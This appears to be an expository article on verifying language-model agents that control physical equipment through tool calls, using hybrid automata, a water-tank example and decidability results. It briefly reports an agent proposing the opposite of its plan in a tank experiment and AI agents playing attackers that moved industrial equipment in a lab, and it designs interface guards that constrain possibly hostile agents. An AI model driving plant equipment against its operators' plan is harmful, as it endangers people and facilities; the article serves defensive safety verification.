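# Verifying AI agents that control physical processes through tool calls

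## How a tool call changes a continuous process

An AI agent controls physical equipment by issuing tool calls, which are discrete commands such as "open the valve" or "set heater 1 to 0.2 watts". The agent, usually a language model, writes each command as structured text, and ordinary software turns that text into a signal to the machine. The physical process, which engineers call the plant, changes continuously, so levels, temperatures and speeds keep changing between calls, including while the agent computes its next command. Computer scientists and control theorists call this combination of discrete commands and continuous change a hybrid system. Since the early 1990s, they have studied what one can prove about such systems, especially whether they can ever reach a dangerous state.

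Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, connected a language model to two small laboratory heaters. The model had to hold their average temperature at a target while a fan blew on one of them. Each call set each heater's power between 0 and 0.3 watts. Decisions took 34 seconds on average, ranging from 10.6 to 72.7 seconds. Meanwhile, the heaters ran at the power the previous call had set, so the temperatures drifted from the model's predictions. This triggered extra rounds of correction, which lengthened the delay further. With a simulated copy of the heaters, which the researchers paused while the model planned, decisions averaged 12.5 seconds.

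Researchers have since tried such agents on other equipment. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) used language models to control a simulated factory. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra moving robots through numerical tool calls on twelve benchmarks. Du and Chan's (2026) survey, *Large Language Models in the Loop*, also covers drones, power grids and greenhouses with live plants.

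### The parts of a hybrid automaton

The standard mathematical model of a hybrid system is the hybrid automaton, which Alur, Courcoubetis, Henzinger and Ho introduced. The definition below follows *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Krishna and Trivedi, 2015), and the water tank example is from *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998).

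A hybrid automaton has a finite set of modes and a finite set of real-valued variables. The tank has two modes, "valve open" and "valve closed", and one variable, the water level x. Each mode has a flow, which is the law for how the variables change during that mode. With the valve open, the level rises at between 1 and 3 cm per second, and with the valve closed it falls at between 2 and 4 cm per second. Krishna and Trivedi write flows as differential equations with a single solution, whereas Henzinger and colleagues allow an interval of rates, which is useful because nobody knows the true rate exactly. The level may follow any smooth path whose slope stays within the interval, and a proof has to cover all of those paths.

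The system changes mode by a jump. Each jump has a guard, a condition on the variables that must hold for the jump to be possible but doesn't force it to happen. Each mode has a staying condition, called the mode's "invariant" in most of the literature, which must hold for as long as the system remains in that mode. When the staying condition is about to fail, the system has to leave by some jump whose guard holds. A guard and a staying condition can together express a deadline. If c is a clock, the guard c ≥ 2 and the staying condition c ≤ 5 mean that the jump must happen between two and five seconds, at a time the model leaves open.

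A jump can also include a reset, which instantly gives a variable a new value. For example, buying shares changes the number held as soon as the order goes through. Opening a valve doesn't reset the water level, which is the same just after the jump as just before.

A state is a mode together with a value for each variable. A run begins in a permitted starting state, then alternates between periods when time passes and the staying condition holds, and jumps. Because rates can vary within their intervals and several jumps may be possible at once, even a small automaton usually has infinitely many runs. The reachable set consists of every state that some run reaches in finitely many steps. A safety property is the claim that no unsafe state is reachable. Simulation can refute this claim by finding one bad run, but it can't establish the claim, however many good runs it produces.

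### A tank, a valve and an agent

An agent now controls the tank's valve. The rates are from Henzinger and colleagues, while the agent and its numbers are illustrative. Every T seconds, the agent reads the level and calls for the valve to be open if the reading is below a threshold S, or closed otherwise. The call takes effect L seconds after the reading. This latency is, for now, shorter than T, so each call takes effect before the next reading. The level must stay between 20 and 100 cm.

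The agent is also an automaton, with a clock and three phases: waiting, "open" call pending, and "close" call pending. Krishna and Trivedi combine two automata by pairing their modes and letting them share actions. When a shared action occurs, both automata make a transition at the same instant. Here, the arrival of a tool call at the valve is a shared action. The combined automaton has six modes, one for each pairing of the two valve positions with the agent's three phases.

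| Part | In the tank with its agent |
|---|---|
| Modes | Valve open or closed, paired with agent waiting, "open" pending or "close" pending |
| Variables | Level x; clock c, the seconds since the last reading |
| Flows | x rises at 1 to 3 cm/s with the valve open and falls at 2 to 4 cm/s with it closed; c rises at 1 |
| Guards | A reading needs c = T, and leads to "open" pending if x < S and to "close" pending if x ≥ S; a call takes effect at c = L |
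| Staying conditions | c ≤ T while the agent waits; c ≤ L while a call is pending |
| Resets | A reading sets c to 0; no jump changes x |
| Start | x = S, valve closed, a reading due at once |

Which thresholds are safe? Suppose the valve is open and a reading finds the level a hair below S. The agent leaves the valve open. The next reading comes T seconds later and shows a level above S, but the call to close lands only after another L seconds. Over that whole stretch the level can rise at 3 cm/s, so it can get to S + 3(T + L). In the other direction, a reading of exactly S leaves a closed valve closed, and the level can sink to S − 4(T + L) before water flows in again. The threshold must therefore satisfy

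20 + 4(T + L) ≤ S ≤ 100 − 3(T + L).

With T = 10 and L = 4, the level can keep moving for 14 seconds after a decision, rising up to 42 cm or falling up to 56 cm. S must therefore be at most 58 and at least 76, so no single threshold works. Suppose S = 67, halfway between, and the level is falling from 67 cm at 4 cm/s with the valve closed. Ten seconds later, the agent reads 27 cm, which is still safe, and correctly decides to open the valve. After another 1.75 seconds, the level passes 20 cm before the command has taken effect, and it has fallen to 11 cm by the time the valve opens.

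With T = 4 and L = 1, the stretch is five seconds, and any S from 40 to 85 works. For instance, a threshold of 60 keeps the level between 40 and 75. In general, a workable threshold exists exactly when 7(T + L) ≤ 80, that is, when T + L is at most about 11.4 seconds.

No single threshold is safe in the slow case, but an agent that also takes the valve's current position into account can run the tank safely with T = 10 and L = 4. It should close an open valve at any reading of 57 or more, and open a closed valve at any reading below 77. The closing threshold is lower than the opening one because both allow for how the water level will change before the call takes effect. If the valve is open at a reading of 57, it stays open for four more seconds, so the level is at least 61 when it closes, and ten seconds of falling bring it to 21 at worst. If the valve is closed at a reading just under 77,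 the level is below 69 when it opens, and ten seconds of rising bring it to just under 99 at worst. The two remaining cases, in which the agent leaves the valve as it is, end at the same limits of 21 and 99. The rule therefore has a safety margin of only one centimetre at each end.

### How features of agents enter the model

Du and Chan describe the language model as a slow supervisor. A fast conventional controller acts on the plant many times a second, and now and then the language model changes that controller's settings. In simplified form, the signal u that reaches the plant at time t is

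u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(t_k)), for t between t_k and t_(k+1),

where κ is the fast controller's rule, θ stands for the settings, and t_k is the moment of the latest successful call. The settings stay in force until another call replaces them, which control engineers call a zero-order hold. In the tank there is no fast controller, and θ is simply the position of the valve.

A held call is easy to model in an automaton. If the agent picks from a short list of options, each option is a mode, and the automaton stays in that mode while the call is held. If the call carries a number, such as a heater power, the number becomes an extra variable whose rate of change is zero in every mode, and each new call resets it.

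The clock c represents latency in the model, where settings that take effect now are based on data one latency old. L is seldom constant for real agents, so the modeller gives it a range, with a guard for the shortest delay and a staying condition for the longest. If the latency in the quick tank varied between 1 and 3 seconds, the safe thresholds would narrow from 40–85 to 48–79, because only the longest delay determines the bounds. Published averages are therefore a poor guide to the safe thresholds. Du, Kuang and colleagues measured a median of 31.9 seconds per decision for GPT-6 Astra and 0.11 seconds for a model built specially for robots. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), which tests agents on games that keep running, the median for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was between 5 and 31 seconds, depending on the type of game. Smaller decision models had medians below two seconds, but one otherwise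 quick model took 13.6 seconds at the 95th percentile in one game. The heater agent's slowest decision took more than twice as long as its average one.

A simulator that stops the plant while the agent computes removes the latency, so its results can be misleading. For the tank with T = 10 and L = 0, every threshold from 60 to 70 is safe. On the real tank, which has four seconds of latency, the level can fall to 9 cm when the agent uses S = 65.

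A call can also fail through a timeout or a lost connection. The old settings then stay in force, so Du and Chan treat the failure like a lost packet in a control network. In the automaton, the pending call gets a second possible jump, which returns the agent to waiting and leaves the valve unchanged. Each failure gives the level another T seconds to move. For the quick tank, if the agent never loses two calls in a row, the stretch grows from five seconds to nine and the range of safe thresholds narrows to 56–73. If it can lose two in a row, the stretch is 13 seconds and no threshold is safe.

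A tool call can also fail silently. Köhle and colleagues built a fault into their simulated factory in which a conveyor command reports success but moves nothing. The modeller needs the same extra jump as before, but the agent's record of the plant can now be wrong. This matters most for more complex rules, such as the one with two thresholds, which depends on the valve's position. If the agent infers that position from its own past calls, one silent failure makes it apply the wrong threshold.

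A language model writes numbers as tokens, the pieces of text that make up its output, so an argument in any fixed format can take only finitely many values. Du and Chan treat this as quantization, the rounding of a signal to a grid. In the automaton, the reset then sends the setting to a point on the grid. Imprecise readings also narrow the safe thresholds, to 42.5–82.5 if the quick tank's gauge can be wrong by up to 2.5 cm in either direction. Du and Chan model a plausible but wrong call as a disturbance of bounded size, and the analysis then depends on whether anyone can justify the bound.

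### How much the agent may change

So far the agent has had one valve and one rule. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) sort agents by how much of the control system they may change while it runs. They call this authority agency, as distinct from autonomy. A thermostat is fully autonomous because it runs without help, but it has no agency because it cannot change its own rule. Their scale has five levels, each including the powers of those below it. The last column of the table applies the scale to the tank.

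| Level | What the agent may change | Resulting system | Example in the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Fixed, or switching by a preset rule | Engineers choose S once |
| 2 | Its memory and parameters | Time-varying | The agent adjusts S as it learns how fast the tank drains |
| 3 | Which tool or control strategy is active, from a fixed list | Switched | The agent chooses between the threshold rule and a planning program |
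| 4 | How the components connect | Hybrid, with changing structure | The agent inserts an estimator between the gauge and the decision |
| 5 | Its goals and the design of the controller | Hybrid, with an evolving design | The agent decides to keep the tank fuller and writes a new rule |

Tool selection appears at level 3 and makes the system a switched system. The agent chooses when the law governing the plant changes, using information that is already out of date. Eslami and Yu show that such switching can destabilize a plant even when every available strategy is stable on its own, and they derive limits on how often the agent may switch. The threshold agent is at level 1, even though it repeatedly opens and closes its valve, because engineers fixed its rule in advance. Replacing it with a language model that can choose the strategy moves the system to level 3, even though the physical equipment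 stays the same.

A hybrid automaton can also describe the higher levels if someone can list the options beforehand. Eslami and Yu assume that the designers fix the tool library and the admissible designs before deployment, even at level 5. An agent that could invent a new kind of tool while running would add modes that the model lacks, so a proof about the model would not cover them.

The threshold agent's guard is x < S, but nobody can write down a language model's guard, because its choice depends on billions of parameters and on whatever text it has read. The cautious first step is to drop the guard and assume the agent could make any call its interface permits. A proof under this assumption still holds if the prompt or the model changes, and it covers both mistaken and hostile agents. In the experiments of *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), a language model controlling a water tank sometimes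 proposed raising the level when the plan was to drain it. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that AI agents playing attackers in an isolated laboratory moved industrial equipment within minutes.

The drawback is that the tank as described becomes unsafe at once, because the agent is permitted to open the valve and never close it. Any guarantee then has to come from the interface. The factory of Köhle and colleagues already has an interface with guards of this sort. Before each decision, a separate program removes from the agent's list every call that the current state rules out, such as inspecting a plate that no one has loaded. For the quick tank, with T = 4 and L = 1, the interface would also have to operate the valve itself, because an agent that makes no call can also cause an overflow. It would close the valve at any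 reading of 85 cm or above and open it at any reading below 40 cm. Between those readings the agent can make any call or none, and the level still stays between 20 and 100 cm, because in five seconds it can rise only from just under 85 cm to just under 100 cm, or fall only from 40 cm to 20 cm.

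## Which safety questions an algorithm can settle

A few lines of arithmetic were enough to find the tank's safe thresholds. A general tool for any agent and any plant would take a hybrid automaton and a set of unsafe states, and determine whether any run reaches one of those states. This is the reachability problem. It is decidable for a class of automata if a single program always stops with the right answer for every automaton in the class, and undecidable if no such program can exist.

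Undecidability applies to a class of systems, so it may still be possible to verify a particular system in that class. For a single system the right answer is either "safe" or "unsafe", so one of two trivial programs, each printing a fixed answer, is correct. An argument made for that system alone may be enough to show which. However, no fixed set of sound proof rules can establish the safety of every safe system in the undecidable class of rectangular automata discussed below. If one could, a program that searched for a proof and for an unsafe run side by side would always finish, and so would decide safety for the whole class, which is impossible. Other rules may cover the safe systems that a given set misses.

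Whether a problem is decidable doesn't determine how long it takes to solve. Some decidable problems take impractically long, while programs have verified individual cases from undecidable classes in under a second.

Henzinger and colleagues describe a procedure, symbolic execution, that can be tried on systems of either kind. It starts from the set of initial states and repeatedly adds every state the system can reach in one jump or one stretch of time. It stops when an unsafe state appears or when a step adds nothing new. For rectangular automata, a computer can carry out each step exactly, so the procedure eventually finds any unsafe state that is reachable. But if the system is safe, the procedure may keep adding states forever.

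### Clocks and regions

A timed automaton is a hybrid automaton whose only continuous variables are clocks. Every clock runs at rate 1, a jump can reset it to zero, and guards compare clocks with constants. Such a model can describe an agent's schedule, such as how long the agent waits between readings and when a call times out, but not the water level.

A clock can take infinitely many values, so a program can't check them one at a time. Alur and Dill, in *A theory of timed automata*, solved this by grouping the values into finitely many regions. Two settings of the clocks belong to the same region if each clock has the same whole-number part in both, the same clocks are at whole numbers, and the fractional parts come in the same order. The order matters because it determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. If x = 0.3 and y = 0.7, y reaches 1 before x does. The same is true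 at x = 0.2 and y = 0.9, so these two settings allow the same sequences of jumps. Once a clock has passed the largest constant in any of its guards, its exact value no longer matters.

If the guards compare x with constants up to 2 and y with constants up to 1, there are 28 regions: 6 points, 14 line segments and 8 open areas. For each region, a program can compute which regions follow as time passes and where each jump leads. These transitions form a finite graph, and searching it settles the reachability problem. The method also works for guards with fractions, because multiplying every constant by a common denominator makes them all whole numbers.

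The number of regions can be enormous. For n clocks with largest constants c₁ to cₙ, Alur and Dill's upper bound is

n! · 2ⁿ · (2c₁ + 2) · … · (2cₙ + 2).

For ten clocks with constants up to 100, the upper bound on the number of regions is about 4 × 10³². Reachability for timed automata is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can decide it using memory polynomial in the length of the automaton's description, but every known algorithm can take exponential time. Krishna and Trivedi still report that tools such as UPPAAL perform well on medium-sized applications, because they handle whole sets of regions at once.

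Symbolic execution can run forever even on a timed automaton. If one clock resets every second and another never resets, each round adds new values for the clock that never resets. Henzinger and colleagues prevent this with a quick preparatory step that makes all clock values above the largest constant interchangeable. So a procedure that runs forever doesn't prove that the problem is undecidable.

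### Why resets matter

In each mode of a rectangular automaton, every quantity's rate of change stays within a fixed interval, and each condition compares a single quantity with constants. The automaton is initialized if every jump that changes a quantity's rate interval also resets that quantity. Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability for initialized rectangular automata is decidable and PSPACE-complete, as it is for timed automata. Their proof turns an automaton with n quantities into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks.

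The translation first replaces each uncertain quantity with two exact ones, which track its lowest and highest possible values. Suppose a level x starts at 60 cm and rises at 1 to 3 cm/s. The lower bound rises at 1 cm/s and the upper bound at 3 cm/s, so after five seconds they are 65 and 75 cm. If a jump with the guard x ≥ 70 happens then, the level must have been at least 70 cm, so the jump also raises the lower bound to 70 cm. The one additional clock handles intervals that exclude their endpoints or have no endpoint.

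The next step is to divide both the upper bound and the constants in its guards by 3, so that the bound runs at rate 1, like a clock. A quantity with rate zero needs no clock, because it keeps the constant that the last jump gave it. There are only finitely many such constants, so the mode can record the current one.

Suppose the valve closes when the upper bound on the level is 75 cm, and the bound then falls at 2 cm/s. The bound is 25 in the old units and −37.5 in the new ones (75 divided by −2). A timed automaton can set a clock to a known constant, but it can't convert an arbitrary value from one unit to another. If the jump resets the level, the new clock starts from a known constant and needs no conversion.

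Henzinger and colleagues also showed that both restrictions are necessary. Reachability is undecidable without resets. It is also undecidable if guards may compare two variables with each other, even when all but one of the variables are ordinary clocks and the remaining one runs at a constant rate other than 1.

### How a stopwatch imitates a computer

A stopwatch is a clock that a jump can pause and later restart from the same value. Henzinger and colleagues proved that adding one stopwatch to timed automata makes reachability undecidable. The same holds for adding any variable that switches between two different constant rates without being reset.

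The proof uses a two-counter machine, a very simple computer with a finite program and two counters, C and D, that hold whole numbers from zero upwards. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or chooses the next line depending on whether a counter is zero. Mitra's *Reachability analysis* gives a program that multiplies two by three: it sets C to 2, then repeatedly adds three to D and subtracts one from C until C is zero. Two-counter machines can still carry out any computation, and Marvin Minsky proved in 1967 that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it ever halts.

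Henzinger and colleagues translate each machine into an automaton that can reach a certain mode exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that decides reachability would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

Each program line becomes a small group of modes. The counters are harder to translate because they can grow without limit, while the automaton's variables stay within fixed bounds. The automaton therefore stores larger numbers as smaller values. The construction is easiest to follow with a variable z that runs at rate 2 or rate 1. A clock c represents counter C, with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 stored as the clock values 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A clock d represents counter D in the same way, and another clock marks rounds of four seconds.

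A clock keeps its value from one round to the next by restarting at zero whenever it reaches 4. If c is 0.5 at the start of a round, it reaches 4 after 3.5 seconds, restarts, and reaches 0.5 again half a second later, when the round ends. The test for whether C is zero takes place between rounds. If C is zero, then c = 2, and otherwise c is at most 1, so two jumps with the guards c = 2 and c ≤ 1 lead to the two possible next lines.

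Subtracting one from C means doubling c, which takes two rounds. Here C goes from 2 to 1:

| Time (s) | What happens | c afterwards | z afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first round begins, with z at rate 2 | 0.5 | any value |
| 3.5 | c reaches 4, and both restart | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | The second round begins, and z switches to rate 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | z reaches 4, and both restart | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | The second round ends | 1 | 1 |

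At four seconds, z changes its rate but keeps the value 1, which is twice the old value of c. An initialized automaton would have to reset z at this jump, which would erase that value.

To add one to C, the automaton runs z at rate 1 in the first round and rate 2 in the second. If c starts at 1, z is 1 after the first round. In the second round, z reaches 8 after 3.5 seconds. c restarts at that moment and ends the round at 0.5. Meanwhile d restarts once in each round and keeps its value. A program that adds one to C twice and then subtracts one changes c from 2 to 1, then to 0.5, then back to 1, in 24 seconds.

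When z is a stopwatch, it runs at rate 1 or 0, and doubling c's value takes three rounds. The automaton first copies c's value into z. In the next round it pauses z until c reaches 4, then lets z run for the rest of the round, which adds c's value a second time. Finally it copies the result back to c. To halve c's value, the automaton guesses a value at an arbitrary moment, doubles it, and continues only if the result equals c. Runs with a wrong guess get stuck, but this doesn't affect reachability, which requires only that some run reaches the target.

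The proof depends on exact real numbers. When C is 50, c must be about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, and the automaton must still distinguish this value from nearby ones. Noise or finite precision might therefore seem to remove the limit.

### Other boundaries

Restricting the number of dimensions can also make a problem decidable. In *On the Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives*, Asarin, Maler and Pnueli divided space into flat-sided regions and gave each region one constant direction and speed. A point moves in a straight line until it enters another region, where it changes direction without any reset. Krishna and Trivedi report that reachability for these systems is decidable in two dimensions and undecidable in three. In the plane a path can't cross itself, which forces it into a repeating pattern that an algorithm can detect. In three dimensions paths can pass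 over and under one another, which makes it possible for the system to simulate a computer. In *Achilles and the Tortoise Climbing Up the Arithmetical Hierarchy*, Asarin and Maler showed that in higher dimensions these systems can encode problems much harder than the halting problem.

Another decidable class allows curved flows but requires more resets. In o-minimal hybrid systems, which Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry introduced, quantities may follow polynomial or exponential curves, but not endless oscillations. Formally, every set of real numbers the model can define must consist of finitely many points and intervals. Every jump must also reset every continuous quantity, whether or not its rate changes. The states then fall into finitely many groups whose members behave alike, much as clock values fall into regions. A water level fails this reset condition even more clearly than it fails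 the one for initialized automata.

Finding the groups requires an algorithm for statements about the functions involved. Such an algorithm exists for polynomials, but for exponentials it depends on Schanuel's conjecture in number theory, as Dantam and Pouly (2021) explain in *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems*. They studied a plant with a single mode, such as a car with boosters of limited thrust, in which the rates of change are linear in the current state and in a bounded input. They left open whether an algorithm can always tell if such a plant can get from one state to another, but proved that one can if the quantities don't influence each other and each grows or decays at a rational rate. So for some realistic plants, the difficulty arises even before an agent switches modes.

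A time limit sometimes makes an undecidable safety question decidable. Krishna, Manasa and Trivedi (2014), in *On The Reachability Problem for Recursive Hybrid Automata*, list rectangular automata among the systems for which this works. That result requires rates of change that are never negative, so it doesn't cover a tank that drains. Krishna, Manasa and Trivedi also found that a time limit isn't enough for timed automata that have five or more clocks and whose components can call one another recursively, as procedures in a program can.

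Checking whether a system can be kept safe can be easy when its controller may change modes at any moment. *Weak Singular Hybrid Automata* (Krishna, Mathur and Trivedi, 2013) discusses such systems with constant rates and a convex safe set. An algorithm can quickly determine whether some schedule of mode changes keeps a system of this kind safe forever. For example, if the tank filled at exactly 2 cm/s and drained at exactly 3 cm/s, a valve that was open 60% of the time would keep the average level steady. A safe schedule shows that a good agent could keep the tank safe, but a safety proof has to cover what the actual agent may do.

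### The tank is outside the class and still easy

Closing the valve changes the level's rate interval without resetting the level, so the tank is not an initialized automaton. Most models of physical plants are not initialized either, because temperatures, speeds and positions also keep their current values when a command changes their rates. Henzinger and colleagues' algorithm gives no guarantee for the tank or for these other models.

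Symbolic execution nevertheless settles the quick tank by hand. Take T = 4, L = 1 and a threshold of 60. Between readings, the valve keeps its old position for one second and then has the position the agent called for during the next three. This gives four cases:

- If the valve is closed and the reading is 60 or more, the level falls by 8 to 16 cm before the next reading.
- If the valve is closed and the reading is below 60, the level changes by between −1 and +7 cm.
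- If the valve is open and the reading is below 60, the level rises by 4 to 12 cm.
- If the valve is open and the reading is 60 or more, the level falls by 3 to 11 cm.

Applying these rules repeatedly gives every level that can occur at a reading. The level approaches the upper ends of 69 and 72 but never reaches them.

| Readings so far | Levels with valve closed (cm) | Levels with valve open (cm) |
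|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | none |
| 2 | 44–52, 60 | none |
| 3 | 44–52, 60 | 43–59 |
| 4 | 44–52, 60 | 43–71 |
| 5 | 44–68 | 43–72 |
| 6 | 44–69 | 43–72 |
| 7 | 44–69 | 43–72 |

The seventh reading adds nothing, so no later reading can either. Between readings, the level can fall from 44 to 40 cm before the valve opens, or rise from just under 72 to just under 75 cm before it closes. The level therefore always stays between 40 and 75 cm, which agrees with the earlier inequality.

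Computers were doing such calculations three decades ago. *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1995) models a tank whose level rises by 1 inch per second with the pump on and falls by 2 inches per second with it off. Commands to the pump take two seconds to work, and the level never changes instantaneously. A program proved in 0.4 seconds that the level stays between 1 and 12 inches. Its method may overestimate the set of states the system can reach but never underestimates it.

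The same researchers analysed a reactor with two cooling rods, each of which has to rest after use. If the temperature reaches its maximum while both are resting, the reactor must shut down. Their program proved that a shutdown never happens when the rods rest for six time units, and found that one can happen when they rest for eight. Each answer took 0.033 seconds.

Another example from Alur and colleagues uses a stopwatch, a feature that makes the general problem undecidable. A gas burner may leak for up to a second at a time, with at least 30 seconds between leaks, and the stopwatch adds up the leaking time. They proved that leaks take up at most a twentieth of any period of a minute or more. Their calculation worked backwards from the states that violate this limit and stopped finding new states after six rounds.

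### From "undecidable" to "unverifiable"

It is tempting to conclude from these theorems that nobody can verify an AI agent in the physical world. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent that sends tool calls to a plant forms a hybrid system. This is true, as long as someone can list the modes.
2. Most such systems are not initialized rectangular automata. This is also true, because physical quantities carry over from one mode to the next.
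3. Without the requirement of resets, no algorithm solves the reachability problem for all rectangular automata. Henzinger and colleagues proved this.
4. Therefore no algorithm can show that this agent is safe with this plant. This doesn't follow.

The theorem means that every algorithm fails on some automaton. It does not show that every algorithm fails on the agent's automaton in particular. Mitra correctly concludes that automatic verification is impossible "for this class of models". Any tool that accepts every rectangular automaton and never gives a wrong answer must therefore sometimes run for ever or stop without an answer.

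A system outside the known decidable class may also belong to another class that is easy to decide. One example is the set of single-threshold tanks with rational T, L and S, where L is shorter than T. The set is infinite and none of the tanks is initialized, yet one program can settle every case by checking S against the inequality derived earlier. General classes are undecidable because they include automata built to imitate computers, and an engineer who designs a plant and its interface can usually avoid building one.

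A better argument for unverifiability is based on the agent rather than the plant. An agent that can run code and keep notes is a general-purpose computer. If its memory were unlimited, no algorithm could always predict whether it would ever make a particular tool call. Real memory is finite, so the question is decidable in principle, but there are too many possible states to search exhaustively.

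This argument rules out one approach to verification, predicting everything the agent will do. The approach from the previous section lets the agent attempt any call and relies on the interface for safety, so the proof doesn't depend on the agent's code or notes. But a failed check is hard to interpret. If some sequence of permitted calls would overflow the tank, the check can't show whether this agent would ever produce it, so the engineer has to tighten the interface or find out more about the agent.

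## Whether noise and finite precision remove the limit

The undecidability proof depends on clock values far smaller than any gauge, valve or agent could measure. Researchers therefore suspected that undecidability came from the idealized mathematics and would never occur in a real system. Asarin and Bouajjani (2001) call this a "folklore conjecture" in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*. It also seemed to fit experience, because some verification tools did finish in practice, as Blanc and Bournez (2023) point out in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*.

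Martin Fränzle's *Analysis of hybrid systems* (1999) made the hope more precise by giving a procedure for checking safety that can fail only if a system's safety depends on the complete absence of noise. The quick tank, with T = 4 and L = 1, is such a system if its threshold is exactly 40 cm. At worst, the level falls for five seconds at 4 cm/s and reaches 20 cm, the lowest level allowed. If the water drained at 4.01 cm/s, the level would reach 19.95 cm. With a threshold of 60 cm, the lowest possible level is 40 cm, so a small error in the rates would not make the tank unsafe.

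Whether noise and finite precision remove the limit depends on how those terms are defined. Researchers have reached different answers using at least four definitions: commands take effect only at fixed times, a run counts only if nearby runs are also possible, the plant's rates contain small errors, or every condition in the model is loosened by a chosen amount.

### Commands at fixed times

Henzinger and Kopke (1997), in *Discrete-time control for rectangular hybrid automata*, studied controllers that read the plant and change its mode only at whole-number times, while the plant changes continuously. They proved that under such a controller, the states of a rectangular automaton fall into finitely many groups, and states in the same group have the same possible futures. This holds even if the rates differ between modes and no jump resets a variable, so it covers plants that the initialized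 class excludes.

In the tank example, each whole-number level forms its own group, and all the levels between two neighbouring whole numbers form another. Suppose the valve is open and the level is between 50 and 51 cm. In one second it rises by 1 to 3 cm. From 50.1 it can reach anywhere from 51.1 to 53.1, and from 50.9 anywhere from 51.9 to 53.9. Both ranges touch the same five groups: 51–52, exactly 52, 52–53, exactly 53, and 53–54. As long as guards compare the level only with whole numbers, its exact position within a group makes no difference. There are 161 groups from 20 to 100 cm, and a run that leaves this range has already failed, so a program can search a finite graph.

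The automaton that simulates a computer doesn't fit this model, because it stores larger numbers as fractions of a second and has to jump at fractional times. If jumps happen only at whole seconds, these fractions can't affect what happens next.

Henzinger and Kopke also gave an algorithm for controller synthesis, which constructs a safe controller instead of checking a given one. The algorithm takes exponential time, and they proved that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. They showed that rectangular automata are a maximal class for this problem, so it can't be solved in general for a wider class.

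The quick tank's agent meets the timing condition because it reads the level every four seconds and its calls take effect exactly one second later. Fractional times also work if they are all multiples of a common unit, such as a tenth of a second. But a language model usually doesn't meet the condition, because it acts whenever it finishes computing, as the heater agent did. An interface can restore the condition by holding each finished call until the next tick of its own clock. If the quick tank's latency varies between 1 and 3 seconds, holding calls until the next whole second leaves only latencies of 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The safe thresholds stay the same because the longest delay is still 3 seconds.

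The interface can't do this for every system. An agent that must respond immediately to an alarm acts at arbitrary times, and so does a float valve that opens by itself when the water reaches a certain height.

Manindra Agrawal and P. S. Thiagarajan proposed a related model, the lazy linear hybrid automaton, for control systems whose sensors and actuators have finite precision and bounded delays. It describes the system at discrete times and requires linear flows, but its guards can be any computable function. An agent with an imprecise gauge and a known maximum latency fits this model quite closely.

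### Bundles of neighbouring runs

Sampling sets a smallest time difference in advance. A weaker assumption keeps time continuous but lets nothing depend on an event happening at one exact instant. Henzinger and Raskin, in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* (2000), examined whether this assumption makes reachability decidable.

Two runs are close if the same events happen in the same order at nearly the same times. If one run has events at 1, 2 and 3 seconds and another has them at 0.9, 2.1 and 3.3 seconds, the distance between the runs is 0.3 seconds, the largest difference. A tube is a set of runs that contains, along with each run, every run sufficiently close to it. The automaton accepts a tube if every run in it is possible or arbitrarily close to a possible one. A single isolated run therefore no longer affects which tubes the automaton accepts. For example, an automaton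 that allows a gap of 1 to 2 seconds between two events accepts the same tubes whether or not the gap can be exactly 1 or 2 seconds.

The original undecidability proof fails under this definition because it represents a whole computation by a single exact run. Henzinger and Raskin repaired it by storing each number as a window instead of a point, with two events marking the ends. Any window strictly between 0.5 and 1, such as 0.6 to 0.9, represents zero. To add one, the automaton halves both ends and requires the next window to lie strictly between the results, 0.3 and 0.45. That window might be 0.32 to 0.43. To subtract one from it, the automaton doubles both ends and requires the next window to lie strictly between 0.64 and 0.86, such as 0.66 to 0.84, which again represents zero.

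Every step leaves some slack, so a slight change in the timing doesn't disturb the computation. Reachability is therefore still undecidable for rectangular automata that accept tubes. It is also undecidable for automata in which every interval excludes its endpoints, so that no guard can test whether x is exactly 1.

The slack is always positive but has no fixed minimum, because each window must fit strictly inside the limits set by the previous one. A longer computation therefore needs finer timing. Henzinger and Raskin distinguish this from discretization, where a single precision applies to all runs. Their result refutes the simplest version of the folklore conjecture, which holds that undecidability disappears once a model cannot test for exact equality.

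### Small errors in the rates

Noise can also act on the plant. *Noisy Turing Machines* traces the study of infinitely small noise back to Anuj Puri, who solved the reachability problem for timed automata with such noise. Asarin and Bouajjani extended the idea to more general systems, including linear hybrid automata and the piecewise-constant systems described earlier.

At noise level ε, the system's rate of change may differ from its prescribed value by any amount less than ε at any moment. The noisy system can do everything the exact system can, and more. A target is reachable under arbitrarily small noise if the noisy system can reach it for every positive ε. Asarin and Bouajjani call a system robust if every target reachable under arbitrarily small noise is also reachable without noise.

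With a threshold of 60, the tank is safe even if every rate is wrong by up to 1 cm/s. With larger errors, the level could fall while the valve is open, and the agent could not stop it. With a threshold of 40, the tank is safe only if the rates have no error.

Asarin and Bouajjani proved that reachability is decidable for robust systems. The algorithm runs two searches side by side:

- One search follows the exact system and eventually finds the target if it is reachable.
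- The other divides the state space into small cubes and draws an arrow from one cube to another wherever a slightly noisy step could lead. If no path in this finite graph leads to the target, the target is unreachable. Otherwise the search starts again with smaller cubes.

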